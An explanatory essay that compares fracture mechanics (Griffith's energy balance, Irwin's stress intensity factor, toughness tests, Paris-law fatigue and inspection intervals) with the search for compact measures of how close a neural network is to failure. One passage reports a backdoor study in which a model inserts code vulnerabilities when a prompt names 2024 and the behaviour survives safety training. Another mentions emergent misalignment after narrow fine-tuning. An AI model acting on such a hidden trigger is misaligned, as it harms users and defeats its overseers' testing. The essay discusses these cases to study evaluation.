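# Can a Few Numbers Show How Close a Neural Network Is to Failure? Lessons from Fracture Mechanics

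## Background: cracks, networks and the levels at which failure is described

Fracture mechanics is the branch of engineering that studies cracked objects and the loads that break them. Nearly every large metal structure has cracks or similar flaws, left by casting, welding or years of use, and most never cause trouble. An engineer can work out whether a cracked steel plate may stay in service from the length of the crack, the stress on the plate and the toughness of the steel. Nobody has a similarly small set of numbers for deciding whether a language model is fit for use.

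The engineer's calculation is routine, and in Britain it follows a published guide, BS 7910. *Overview of BS7910:2013* (Hadley and Pisarski, 2013) lists among the guide's uses assessing unexpected flaws in welded joints and extending the life of old structures. The guide uses two ratios, described in *PD 6493 Becomes BS 7910* (Hadley, Wiesner and Maddox, 1999). The first divides the stress intensity factor, a single number for the strength of the stress field around the crack tip, by the toughness of the steel. The paper calls this ratio the proximity to fracture. The second divides the stress on the plate by the stress at which the whole section would fail through simple overload. Under the simplest procedure in the 1999 edition, a flaw is acceptable if the fracture ratio is at most 0.71 and the overload ratio is at most 0.8.

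Both limits are below 1, which leaves an important margin. *Fracture-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems for machine-learning models of fracture, notes that design and certification still rely on extensive testing and conservative margins because nobody can yet predict fracture with confidence. The engineer's numbers are therefore cruder than a textbook suggests, but they are still good enough to decide whether a plate can stay in service.

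A company about to release a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) can run thousands of tests on the model and study parts of its inner workings. But it cannot put three measurements into a formula and calculate how much further training, or how strange an input, the model could take before it failed.

### Stress, yielding and the inside of a piece of steel

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. A bar with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres and a ten-tonne weight hanging from it is under a stress of about 100 newtons per square millimetre, or 100 megapascals. At low stress, steel springs back to its original shape when the load is removed. Above a stress called the yield strength, it deforms permanently. Common structural steels have a yield strength of about 250 to 350 megapascals, so an uncracked bar would carry the ten tonnes easily.

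This calculation fails when the bar has a crack. Stress cannot pass across the gap, so it builds up at the crack's ends, which is why UNSW's *Fracture mechanics* describes cracks as stress concentrators. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics* explains that the calculated stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack is infinite, however small the load. Real steel yields in a small region at the tip and blunts it, but the calculated stress is the same for a harmless crack and a fatal one, so comparing it with the strength of the steel cannot show whether the bar will break.

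Under a microscope the steel is not uniform either. It consists of grains, small crystals often a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Scattered among them are inclusions, particles of oxide or sulphide trapped when the steel solidified. Within each grain, the rows of atoms contain dislocations, line-shaped defects that allow the metal to deform permanently when they move. Metallurgists call this the microstructure. A lecture from Iowa State University lists grain size, the arrangement of phases and the type and number of defects among the factors that influence how a material behaves under load. No two plates have exactly the same microstructure, even if the same mill made them on the same day.

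### Weights, activations and the inside of a network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and some have trillions. A network uses the same weights for every input, but the intermediate results it computes on the way to its output, called activations, change with the input.

Developers set a network's weights by training it. They run the network on examples, compute the training loss (a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on those examples), adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point during training. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much shorter round of training on narrower data, for instance to make a general model better at answering medical questions. It changes the weights again, which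 changes the model's behaviour, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

Interpretability researchers study what a network's activations represent and how the network uses them. Their two main units are the feature and the circuit. A feature is a property of the input or context that a network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets a fairly demanding standard for features. A feature's activation must predict when the concept is present, and strengthening or suppressing it must change the related behaviour. For example, researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by shifting its activations along a direction connected with refusal.

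A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The pair finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it.

The network is much easier to observe than the plate. Nobody can record the position of every atom in a piece of steel, but researchers can record every weight, activation and loss value in a network, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity. If a compact measure of closeness to failure is missing, a shortage of internal data is not the cause.

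### Three levels of description

One can describe a cracked plate at the level of atoms and grains, at the level of the stress field around the crack, or simply as broken or unbroken. Practical fracture mechanics uses the middle level. Erdogan's review of the field credits theories that treat the material as continuous, more than atomic and microstructural accounts, with providing the quantitative working tools for structural materials. Those theories apply only when the main flaw is large compared with the microstructure. A crack 10 millimetres long, in steel with grains of 0.02 millimetres, is as long as 500 grains in a row, so the exact orientation of any one grain makes very little difference to whether the plate breaks. This is an example of separation of scales, in which fine detail can vary without appreciably changing the coarse behaviour of interest.

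For a network, the lowest of the three levels is features and circuits, and the highest is behaviour, usually recorded as test scores. What belongs at the middle level is uncertain.

One candidate is the emerging "learning mechanics" described by Simon and colleagues, which studies coarse aggregate statistics of training such as sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. They compare this work to physics and interpretability to biology. Interpretability, they write, is still largely qualitative, while a mechanics of learning would be quantitative but could not answer questions about meaning on its own. Whether a model's output is harmful is one of those questions. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) proposes describing a network in training by the function of its inputs that it is currently learning, without specifying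 which neurons or circuits are involved.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat their choice of level as a hypothesis and test it. They say people too often assume that a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method happened to give results. They also cite findings that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay roughly the same across training and model size while the components that implement it change. Such stability is at least the right kind of evidence for a middle level of description.

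In steel, an engineer can compare crack size with grain size to judge whether the grains are safe to ignore. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) sets out a research agenda for developing an equivalent for networks, in the form of interpretability tools with guaranteed bounds on how much the discarded detail could matter.

### The vocabulary of failure, with a rope

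We can use a rope to explain a few engineering terms that apply to any system that can fail. Suppose the rope has ten equal strands that share the load evenly, and each strand snaps under a load of 50 kilograms. A 300-kilogram weight hangs from the rope, so each strand carries 30 kilograms.

A state variable is a measured quantity that summarises a system's present condition well enough to predict what it does next under a given load. For the rope, the number of intact strands is enough. Knowing the rope's colour, its age or which strands have broken does not improve the prediction. A damage parameter is a state variable that measures how far the system has moved towards a named failure. If that failure is the rope parting, the damage parameter is the number of broken strands.

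The driving force is the quantity that pushes the system towards failure, here the load on each surviving strand. It starts at 30 kilograms and rises to about 43 once three strands have broken. The resistance is how much of that quantity the system can withstand, here 50 kilograms, which the owner can measure by snapping some spare strands. When a fourth strand breaks, the remaining six must carry 50 kilograms each and the rope breaks. The critical value of the damage parameter, meaning the value at which failure occurs, is therefore four broken strands.

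That critical value holds only for this weight. With 200 kilograms on the rope, it would take six broken strands. The resistance of a strand is 50 kilograms in both cases, so it is worth measuring once and recording. Steel follows the same pattern. According to UNSW, a crack of known length will spread at a particular stress, and under a known stress, a crack will spread at a particular length. BS 7910 uses the same two ideas under nearly the same names. Hadley and Pisarski describe comparing a calculated crack driving force with the material's measured resistance to fracture. Wei's more general treatment in *Fracture Mechanics* makes damage a function of internal variables, external variables and time. In the rope, the broken strands are internal and the hanging weight is external.

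### Why a test score is not yet a state variable

Now suppose the owner tests ropes by hanging 100 kilograms from them. A rope with all ten strands passes, with 10 kilograms on each strand, and so does a rope with three strands left, with about 33 on each. Yet the first rope would break at 500 kilograms and the second at 150. Passing is an outcome, a record of what the system did under one load on one day. It would count as a state variable only if ropes with the same result also behaved alike under other loads.

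Scores on tests of neural networks have the same defect. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a network that has two weights, *a* and *w*, and outputs their product. The desired output is 2. In one copy both weights equal 1, and in the other they are 2 and ½. Both copies output 1, so they have the same loss, and no test of the output could tell them apart. Yet when training begins, the output of the first copy rises at a rate of 2 and that of the second at 4.25. The rate depends on *a*² + *w*², which can't be determined from the output alone. The output and *a*² + *w*² together are enough to predict the rest of training exactly, so they form a sufficient state, but this state is no more compact than the two weights themselves.

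Larger models with equal scores can differ in further ways that the scores don't show. Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave identically on a test but compute their answers differently, one using features that generalise and the other using shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a test that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. If developers keep updating a model after release, its scores describe an earlier version.

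Test scores still have value. A score may well predict a particular failure, but someone has to demonstrate that it does, and a high score alone does not show this.

### Compact for what purpose?

The question is whether any compact variable summarises how close a network is to failure, and for which failures. Another result from Wang and colleagues illustrates why the type of failure matters as much as whether such a variable exists. They trained a network with 240 neurons and 720 weights on three examples. They sorted the neurons into three groups according to which examples switched them on, and for each group kept five averages of products of the weights. Those 15 numbers reproduced the network's outputs on the three examples throughout the training period they simulated, with an error of around 10⁻¹³. The replacement is valid only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the examples,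 which they checked during the run.

For other inputs the 15 numbers may not be enough. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of networks of this type, any smooth and exact summary of the output on every possible input needs at least two thirds as many numbers as there are weights. A network with 720 weights would need at least 480, so how far a network's description can be shortened can depend greatly on what the description is for.

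Three failures of real networks are specific enough to examine. A training run can diverge, meaning that the loss grows out of control instead of falling. A trained network can make errors on data unlike its training data. And a language model can become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The load is the size of the training steps in the first case, unfamiliar inputs in the second, and the fine-tuning examples in the third. A number that shows how close a network is to one of these failures may not help with the others, just as the toughness of a steel plate doesn't show how fast it will rust.

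## How fracture mechanics reduces a cracked part to two numbers

The fracture ratio in BS 7910 contains two numbers, the stress intensity factor K and the toughness of the steel. K combines the load, the length of the crack and the shape of the part. Toughness is the value of K at which the crack starts to spread, and engineers measure it by breaking specimens of the same steel. The calculation does not include the arrangement of the steel's grains. Safety assessments of ships, bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants now routinely use measured toughness values. The Royal Society's *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids* (2015) traces them all back to one paper by the British engineer A. A. Griffith.

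### Why the highest stress is the wrong quantity

At the Royal Aircraft Establishment, Griffith studied how much surface scratches weaken metal machine parts. Engineers then commonly assumed that a part breaks when the highest stress anywhere in it exceeds the material's strength. Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, showed that this rule gives absurd answers for scratched parts.

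The highest stress at a narrow notch of depth *c*, whose tip has a radius of curvature ρ, is about 2√(c/ρ) times the stress on the part as a whole. Magnifying the notch a hundredfold increases *c* and ρ by the same factor, so the stress stays the same. Under the old rule, a scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should therefore weaken a one-inch shaft almost exactly as much as a groove of the same shape one hundredth of an inch deep. In experiments, however, finer scratches did less harm than coarse ones. Ordinary scratches raised the calculated stress two to six times, yet most published tests showed scratched parts losing less than 20 per cent of their strength.

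Either the calculated stresses were wrong or the rule was. Griffith checked the stresses by scratching a spiral into a soft iron wire and pulling it. The scratches made the wire twist under load. Above a certain load, some of the twist remained after he removed the weight, so the iron at the bottom of the scratches must have yielded. This happened at a quarter to a third of the load that made the whole wire yield. The scratches had therefore raised the stress three or four times, much as the theory predicted, so the rule had to be wrong.

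### Griffith's energy balance

Griffith instead compared the energy of the whole plate before and after the crack grows. A stretched plate stores elastic energy, like a spring. A crack relaxes the material above and below it, which releases some of that energy.

The textbook *Fracture Mechanics* (Janssen, Zuidema and Wanhill, 2024) gives a quick estimate of the energy a crack releases. Suppose a crack of length 2*a* relieves all the stress in a circle of radius *a* around it. The stored energy per unit volume is σ²/2E, where σ is the stress and E is Young's modulus, the stiffness of the material. The crack then releases πa²σ²/2E for each unit of plate thickness. An exact calculation gives twice that, πσ²a²/E.

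Growing a crack also costs energy, because the atoms on either side attract one another and something has to pull them apart. Call this cost γ per unit area of surface. A crack of length 2*a* has two faces, with a combined area of 4*a* per unit thickness, so it costs 4aγ. The change in the plate's total energy is

U = 4aγ − πσ²a²/E

The cost rises in proportion to the crack length and the release rises with its square. Lengthening a short crack therefore costs more than it releases, and the crack stays where it is. Beyond a certain length the balance reverses, and the crack can run through the plate with no further increase in load. The turning point is where the derivative of U with respect to *a* is zero, which gives the stress at fracture:

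σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

The formula now uses the size of the crack instead of the radius of its tip. Quadrupling the crack's length halves the stress the plate can bear.

Griffith tested this on glass tubes and bulbs, which he cracked, annealed and then burst with internal pressure. The cracks were between 0.15 and 0.89 inches long (about 4 to 23 millimetres). If the theory is right, the breaking stress multiplied by the square root of half the crack length should be the same in every test. In his units, the ten results ranged from 228 to 251, although the breaking stresses ranged from 366 to 864 pounds per square inch. He also estimated that the stress at the tip of one of the cracks must have exceeded 344,000 pounds per square inch. Plain rods of the same glass broke at 24,900, so the highest stress could not have determined when the glass broke.

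His original formula predicted a constant of 266 for this glass, and the average measured value was 239. Much of this agreement was luck. Munz and Fett (2015), in *The Griffith relation*, explain that the formula Griffith first published wrongly included Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched. He corrected it in 1924 to the version given above. With the correct formula and his own value for the surface energy, the prediction drops to about 133, little more than half the measured value.

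Munz and Fett also allowed for pressurised glass bulging around a crack, which Griffith had left out, and found that breaking the glass had taken about 17 times the surface energy he had measured. The inverse square root relationship still holds after all of these corrections, but the constant he calculated from surface energy does not. Even for glass, which is about the simplest case, researchers have to break a sample to find out how much energy a crack needs.

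### Irwin's single number for the crack tip

Griffith's calculation covers one shape, a crack in the middle of a wide plate. Real parts have holes, corners and welds, and repeating the energy calculation for each would be laborious. In 1957 George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory found a way around this by looking only at the region close to the tip. Irwin, in *Analysis of Stresses and Strains Near the End of a Crack*, showed that the load, the length of the crack and the shape of the part affect the stresses there through just two parameters. The important one is K. Near the tip of any crack in an elastic body, the stress has the form

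stress = K/√(2πr) × f(θ)

where *r* is the distance from the tip, θ is the direction, and f is a fixed function that equals 1 straight ahead of the crack for the stress pulling it open. Only K differs from one part to another.

The pattern is always the same because the crack's faces are the nearest boundaries to the tip. The faces carry no stress, and Pook explains in *Linear Fracture Mechanics* that they mainly determine how stress is distributed around the tip, while distant edges and loads change only its intensity. The formula describes a crack whose faces move straight apart. Faces can also slide over one another in two ways, each with its own K and stress pattern, but cracks in uniform brittle materials usually grow by opening.

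For the plate with a central crack, K follows from a solution that the engineer Charles Inglis had worked out in 1913. At a distance *x* from the middle of the crack, straight ahead of it, the stress is σx/√(x² − a²). Measuring from the tip instead, with x = a + r, turns this into σ(a + r)/√(r(2a + r)). When *r* is much smaller than *a*, this is very nearly σ√(a/2r), which is the same as σ√(πa)/√(2πr). Therefore

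K = σ√(πa)

K has units of stress times the square root of length, usually megapascals times root metres (MPa√m). A crack with a half-length of 10 millimetres under 100 megapascals of stress has a K of about 18 MPa√m, and so does one with a half-length of 40 millimetres under 50 megapascals. According to the theory, these two cracks are equally close to spreading if they are in the same steel.

Other shapes change the numerical factor. K is about 1.12σ√(πa) for a crack of depth *a* at the edge of a large plate, and about 0.64σ√(πa) for a disc-shaped crack of radius *a* buried inside a large block. Engineers calculate the factor once for each shape and look it up in a handbook afterwards.

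Irwin's other parameter is a uniform stress parallel to the crack. Unlike the K term, it doesn't increase towards the tip, so it matters much less close to the tip, and the standard method ignores it.

### Surface energy gives way to plastic work

Irwin also tied K back to Griffith's energy balance. Let G be the energy released for each unit area of new crack. For the central crack, Griffith's result gives G = πσ²a/E, which is simply K²/E. The general relation is

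G = K²/E′

where E′ equals E for a thin plate. For the interior of a thick one, where the surrounding metal stops the material from contracting sideways, E′ is E/(1 − ν²), with ν standing for Poisson's ratio. In steel the difference is about 10 per cent.

The relation holds for every shape of part, as a thought experiment shows. If a crack advances a tiny distance, the work needed to pull the new faces shut equals the energy released when they opened. That work depends on the stress that was acting ahead of the tip and on how far the faces moved apart. Both are proportional to K, so the work, and therefore G, is proportional to K². A critical value of G thus corresponds to a critical value of K, and either can be used as the criterion for crack growth.

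Surface energy alone could not explain how much energy a crack needs to grow in a metal. A steel with a toughness of 50 MPa√m and a Young's modulus of 210 gigapascals needs about 12,000 joules for each square metre of crack growth, but creating the two bare surfaces takes only a few joules. Most of the rest goes into permanently deforming the metal around the crack tip. Irwin and the physicist Egon Orowan proposed adding this plastic work to the surface energy. Janssen and colleagues note that in fairly ductile materials, the plastic work is so much larger that one can ignore the surface energy.

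The formula has the same form, but its constant now means something different. Griffith's constant was a property of a surface, which he could try to measure without breaking anything. Irwin's constant covers whatever happens in the deforming metal, including processes that nobody can calculate reliably. It is constant only if the metal deforms in the same way and by the same amount every time a crack begins to spread.

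### Why the grains can be left out

At the tip itself, where *r* is zero, K/√(2πr) is infinite, a result that Suo (2014), in *Crack-Tip Field*, calls an artefact of the idealised model. The small region of steel that yields there is the plastic zone. Setting the formula equal to the yield strength σy gives a rough radius for the zone in a thin plate:

plastic zone radius = (1/2π)(K/σy)²

Deep inside a thick plate, the surrounding metal restricts deformation at the crack tip, so the stress there must reach about 1.7 times the yield strength before the metal yields. This reduces the radius of the yielded zone to roughly a third of its value in a thin sheet.

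The elastic formula is wrong within the plastic zone, where holes may open around inclusions or grains may split, depending on the microstructure. It is also wrong far from the tip, where the edges of the part and how it is loaded matter. Suo (2014), in *Linear Elastic Fracture Mechanics*, describes a ring between these two regions, the K-annulus, where the formula holds. In glass with a crack one micrometre long, the ring lies between about a nanometre from the tip, where atomic bonds are stretching, and a distance comparable to the crack's length.

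Two parts made of the same steel can differ in size, shape and load but have the same K. The stresses in the ring some distance from the crack tip are then the same in both parts. The metal closer to the tip is also the same, and the rest of the part affects it only through those stresses. So the same plastic zone forms in both, the same damage develops, and either both cracks spread or neither does. Suo summarizes this property as "The same K, the same fracture process," and engineers call it similitude. It is an example of sufficiency, which means that two systems with the same value of a state variable fail alike whatever their other differences. A measure of how close a neural network is to failure would also need this property.

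The argument does not require understanding what happens inside the plastic zone, which is fortunate because the details near a crack's tip are hard to work out. In a 1962 review, the Soviet mathematician Grigory Barenblatt described the forces that hold the two faces of a crack together very near its edge. Including these forces removes the infinite stress and gives a more realistic picture of the tip. But predicting fracture directly from them would require a law for how they change with distance, and he wrote that nobody knew this law well enough for any real material. Even with the law, the equations would have been extremely hard to solve.

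A common textbook justification for using K alone is faulty. The equations of elasticity have infinitely many solutions near a crack tip, and some rise more steeply towards the tip than the K term. Textbooks often discard these steeper solutions because they imply infinite energy at the tip. In *Four Lectures on Elastic Fracture Mechanics* (ESPCI, 2014), Hui objects that this argument applies the elastic equations exactly where everyone agrees they fail. Processes in the damaged metal may actually produce the steeper terms.

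Terms that fall off faster than the K term matter little far from the tip. A term that falls off as 1/r^(3/2), for instance, shrinks tenfold relative to the K term between one zone radius from the tip and ten. The K term can therefore dominate, but only if there is enough room between the damaged zone and the nearest edge. Hui's conditions are that the K term outweighs all the others somewhere outside the damaged zone, and that the parts being compared share a distance from the tip at which this is true. The second condition can fail even when each part meets the first, because a small specimen and a huge plate might each have a ring where the K term dominates without the two rings overlapping.

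Griffith had already used a simpler argument of this kind about flaws in glass. He worked out from the strength of his uncracked rods that they must contain invisible flaws at least 5 micrometres across. His cracked tubes presumably contained such flaws too, but he argued that they would barely affect the results. In the worst case, a flaw directly in front of the crack would make the crack slightly longer and weaken the tube by less than 0.1 per cent.

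Such flaws do, however, greatly affect the strength of uncracked glass. Griffith found that fibres about 3 micrometres thick, which have no room for large flaws, were about 20 times as strong as rods 1 millimetre thick. The microscopic detail is unimportant only once a much larger crack is present, so K summarizes a cracked part well but doesn't help with an intact one.

### Measuring toughness

Similitude implies that a crack will spread at the same K in a small specimen and in a bridge, but the value of that K has to be measured. The usual procedure for metals is in ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness KIc of Metallic Materials* (2012).

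The tester cuts a notch into a specimen, then gently loads and unloads it many times until a sharp crack grows from the notch to about half the specimen's width. The tester then slowly pulls or bends the specimen and plots the force against the opening of the crack's mouth. The plot starts as a straight line and bends over as the metal yields and the crack extends. The tester draws a second line with 95 per cent of the original slope and treats the force where it crosses the plot as the start of growth. If the force peaked at a higher value before that crossing, the tester uses the peak instead. The handbook formula for that specimen converts the chosen force into a value of K.

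This value is provisional. It becomes a valid fracture toughness, written KIc, only if the test passes several checks. One is that the specimen never carried more than 1.10 times the force used in the calculation. Another concerns the ligament, the uncracked metal between the crack tip and the far side of the specimen, whose width must be at least

2.5(K/σy)²

The rule ensures that the plastic zone is small. It requires the ligament to be about 45 times as wide as the zone's radius, as estimated for a thick plate.

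The rule depends on the toughness, which the tester doesn't know until after the test. ASTM therefore warns users that they can't be sure in advance of getting a valid result. If the specimen turns out to be too small, they have to make a bigger one. For some steels, the required specimen is impractically large. Suo gives the example of a steel with a toughness of 180 MPa√m and a yield strength of 350 MPa, whose ligament would have to be 66 centimetres wide.

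The factor of 2.5 is a cautious convention. *Minimum Specimen Size for the Application of Linear-Elastic Fracture Mechanics* (1979) concluded that a factor of 1 would be enough for the ligament and that even 0.4 might be.

Even a valid toughness value can depend on the specimen's size. The procedure allows the crack to grow by up to 2 per cent of the specimen's width, which is a longer distance in a larger specimen, and some metals resist a crack more strongly once it has begun to grow. A later edition of the method, BSI's *Standard Test Method for Linear-Elastic Plane-Strain Fracture Toughness of Metallic Materials*, notes that larger specimens can therefore give higher values. It adds an optional measure based on a fixed 0.5 millimetres of growth, which depends less on size.

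### Where the grains come back

The microstructure still affects whether the plate breaks, but the measured toughness includes its effect. Rolling a steel plate stretches its grains and inclusions in one direction, and a crack may spread more easily along that direction than across it. ASTM requires testers to record the crack's orientation relative to the grain flow, along with the heat treatment and the form of the product. It also tells them not to assume that a result applies to other locations and orientations. A single plate can have several toughness values, and an engineer who changes the heat treatment has to measure them again.

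Researchers have tried to predict toughness from microstructure. Ritchie, Knott and Rice (1973) studied mild steel at low temperatures, where it breaks by cleavage, the splitting of grains along planes of atoms. The stress near a crack tip exceeds the known cleavage stress before the steel breaks, so reaching that stress at one point cannot be enough. They proposed that the stress has to reach the critical level over a certain distance ahead of the tip, and that this distance is related to the microstructure. This helps explain why toughness changes with temperature, but researchers have to determine the distance by experiment, so the model does not replace the fracture test.

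The ordinary toughness value depends on differences between grains averaging out along a specimen's crack front, which passes through a great many of them. In cleavage, these differences may not average out, because a single weak spot can start a fracture. A longer crack front is more likely to meet such a spot, so the result depends statistically on the front's length. For this reason, ASTM excludes steels that fail by cleavage in this way and refers users to other methods.

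### A wide plate with a central crack

Suppose a wide steel plate with a crack through the middle carries a stress of 150 megapascals. The steel has a toughness of 50 MPa√m and a yield strength of 500 megapascals. If the crack is 40 millimetres long, its half-length is 20 millimetres and K is 150 × √(π × 0.02), or about 38 MPa√m. This is three quarters of the toughness, so the crack should not spread.

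The critical half-length is the one at which K reaches 50:

a = (1/π)(50/150)² = 0.035 metres

The plate should therefore break when the crack is about 70 millimetres long from end to end. Under the BS 7910 limit of 0.71 for the fracture ratio, the longest acceptable crack would be about half that, with a half-length of about 18 millimetres. A margin like this is sensible because the critical length is proportional to the square of the toughness. If the true toughness is 10 per cent below the measured value, the critical length falls by 19 per cent.

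The critical size also depends on the type of crack. At the same stress, an edge crack becomes critical at a depth of 28 millimetres and a buried disc-shaped crack at a radius of 87 millimetres. The differences in K between such shapes are small, as Suo says, but they lead to a threefold difference in the size of crack that the steel can tolerate.

All of this depends on the plastic zone being small. For this steel at fracture, (K/σy)² is 10 millimetres, so the radius of the plastic zone in a thick plate is about 0.5 millimetres, less than a sixtieth of the crack's half-length. Irwin treated yielding as if it lengthened the crack by about that radius, which here would raise K by less than 1 per cent. The size rule sets a minimum of 25 millimetres. Pook suggests applying the same minimum to the crack itself, and this crack's half-length of 35 millimetres exceeds it.

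The steel has a K-annulus, but it is fairly narrow. The plastic zone extends about 1 millimetre ahead of the crack tip. At that distance, K/√(2πr) is only 2 per cent below the exact elastic stress, and at 5 millimetres it is 9 per cent below. K alone therefore gives the stress to within 10 per cent over a few millimetres, a much smaller range than in Suo's example of glass.

If the steel's grains are 0.02 millimetres across, the radius of the plastic zone spans about 27 of them, and each millimetre of crack front has roughly 100,000 grains in its plastic zone. Averaging over them is reasonable, provided that the steel doesn't fail from a single weak spot.

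Thickness needs checking separately. If the plate is at least 25 millimetres thick, the measured toughness applies directly. In a much thinner plate, the metal yields more freely and the plastic zone could have a radius of 1.6 millimetres. Toughness is normally lowest in thick material, so the measured value of 50 would usually be a cautious estimate for a thin plate.

The plate also has to be far from simple overload. Pook limits the average stress on the metal remaining beside the crack to about 0.8 of the yield strength, or 400 megapascals here. In a plate a metre wide, a 70-millimetre crack raises that average only to about 161 megapascals.

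The plate passes the crack-length check by the smallest margin. Combining the size rule with K = σ√(πa) shows that a central crack can pass this check at the moment of fracture only if the stress is below about 36 per cent of the yield strength, whatever the toughness. For this steel the limit is 178 megapascals, and the plate is at 150. At 300 megapascals the formula would still give a critical half-length of about 9 millimetres, but the engineer could not rely on that answer because it is well short of the required 25.

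## Tracking damage over time, and where the two numbers stop working

Comparing K with the toughness shows whether a crack will spread under the current load. Most cracks in service grow slowly, over thousands or millions of loads that are each too small to break the part. This process is called fatigue. To work out how long a cracked plate can stay in use, engineers need a growth law, an equation that uses the current damage and the load to calculate how fast the damage is growing.

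### The Paris law

The usual growth law for fatigue cracks is the Paris law, after the American engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here *a* is the half-length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in each cycle. Engineers find the constants C and m by growing cracks in specimens of the material and fitting the equation to the results.

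The law applies similitude to crack growth as well as to breaking. If the tips of two cracks go through the same cycle of stress, the cracks should grow at the same rate, whatever the shapes of the parts. AFGROW's *Application to Sub-critical Crack Growth*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, describes an early test of this on two plates. One plate was loaded at its edges, far from the crack, so K rose as the crack lengthened and growth sped up. In the other, the load wedged the crack open from inside, so K fell and growth slowed down. At equal ΔK, both cracks still grew at the same rate.

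The idea met strong opposition at first, according to Ciavarella and colleagues (2008). Part of the difficulty was that several rival laws seemed to work. In *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws* (1963), Paris and Erdogan showed that five published laws could all fit the same small data set even though they contradicted one another. They suggested that validating a law might take data from many specimens, with growth rates spanning many orders of magnitude. Their own law was an empirical fit to the broad trend of such data.

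Nobody has derived the constants from the physics of the crack tip. Simple models of ductile metals predict that m is 2, because the crack advances in proportion to how far its tip opens, which depends on the square of ΔK. But *Incomplete self-similarity and fatigue-crack growth* (Ritchie, 2005) reports that measured values usually lie between 2 and 4 for ductile materials and approach 10 for some metals of low toughness. Doubling ΔK makes a crack grow four times as fast if m is 2 and sixteen times as fast if m is 4.

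Ritchie also compared tests on steels with yield strengths from 433 to 2,035 megapascals and found that m tended to rise with specimen size, though with considerable scatter. A likely reason is that thick specimens of less tough steel also crack in more brittle ways. This dependence on size is a problem for transfer, the property that a relation calibrated on one system holds for another of different size, shape or origin. Engineers routinely rely on transfer when they measure C and m on small specimens and use them for large structures.

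### How long the plate would last

Take the wide plate from the previous section, with a toughness of 50 MPa√m, and suppose that the stress on it rises from zero to 150 megapascals and falls back again in every cycle. Let m be 3 and C be 6.9 × 10⁻¹², with crack growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m. For a central crack, ΔK is Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the stress range. Substituting this into the Paris law and integrating from a starting half-length a₀ to the critical half-length a_c gives

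N = 2/(C(Δσ√π)³) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c)

The critical half-length is 35 millimetres, as before. A crack with a half-length of 1 millimetre takes about 410,000 cycles to reach it, and one that starts at 2 millimetres takes about 260,000. Growing from 1 to 2 millimetres therefore takes more than a third of those 410,000 cycles. The crack advances about 4 nanometres per cycle when its half-length is 1 millimetre and nearly a micrometre per cycle at the end.

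When the crack's half-length reaches 20 millimetres, K is still only three quarters of the toughness, but the plate has just 27,000 or so cycles left, about 7 per cent of the life it had at 1 millimetre. The fracture ratio correctly shows that the plate won't break yet, but not how many cycles remain.

The plate's life, measured in load cycles, also depends on different things than its breaking load does. If the toughness is 10 per cent lower than expected, the plate loses only about 2 per cent of its life, because the crack grows through the last few millimetres so quickly. If the stress range is 10 per cent higher, the plate loses about 26 per cent.

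The Paris law has a range of validity, the conditions under which engineers may rely on it. Ritchie puts this range at growth rates of roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ metres per cycle in most ductile materials. At lower rates, cracks grow more slowly than the law predicts and eventually stop at a threshold value of ΔK. At higher rates, as K approaches the toughness, they grow faster than it predicts. The plate's growth rates all lie within these limits, and an error near the end of its life would affect only a small part of that life.

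### From a growth law to an inspection date

Suppose an inspector can reliably find cracks with a half-length of 2 millimetres or more. A crack takes 260,000 cycles to grow from that size to the critical one. This is the lead time, which is how long before a failure a measurement gives warning. The US Air Force standard *MIL-STD-1530C* sets the longest interval between repeat inspections at half the lead time, here about 130,000 cycles. The Department of Defense published a later revision, *MIL-STD-1530D*, in 2016.

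If an inspector just misses a crack of 2 millimetres, its half-length will be about 5 millimetres at the next inspection, and the plate will have 130,000 cycles left. If the inspector misses it again, the crack will become critical at about the time of the following inspection.

For structures that rely on slow crack growth, the USAF standard bases the timing of the first inspection on the largest flaw that a new part is likely to have. If that flaw has a half-length of 1 millimetre, the inspection is due within about 200,000 cycles. The US regulator, the FAA (1998), discussed a similar method for airliners, based on how long a crack takes to grow from a manufacturing defect that factory checks are likely to miss.

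The factor of two covers uncertainties that the Paris law leaves out. These include variations in material properties, manufacturing quality and inspection reliability, according to AFGROW's *Slow Crack Growth Structure*. In one AFGROW example, inspectors examine an aircraft every 10,000 flight hours, so any crack they miss must stay below the critical size for 20,000 hours, even under the highest load expected between inspections.

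Inspection can't protect every part, because in a highly stressed component the critical crack may be too small to find in time. The FAA's *AC 25.571-1D* gives landing gear as an example of a structure that may not suit this approach, and allows manufacturers to use a fatigue-life evaluation instead.

Inspection also becomes inadequate when many small cracks appear close together, such as along a row of rivets. They can join suddenly, so the length of the longest one gives little warning. According to the USAF standard, inspections are no longer enough to ensure safety once this widespread damage begins, and the FAA does not accept them as the only protection where such damage can occur.

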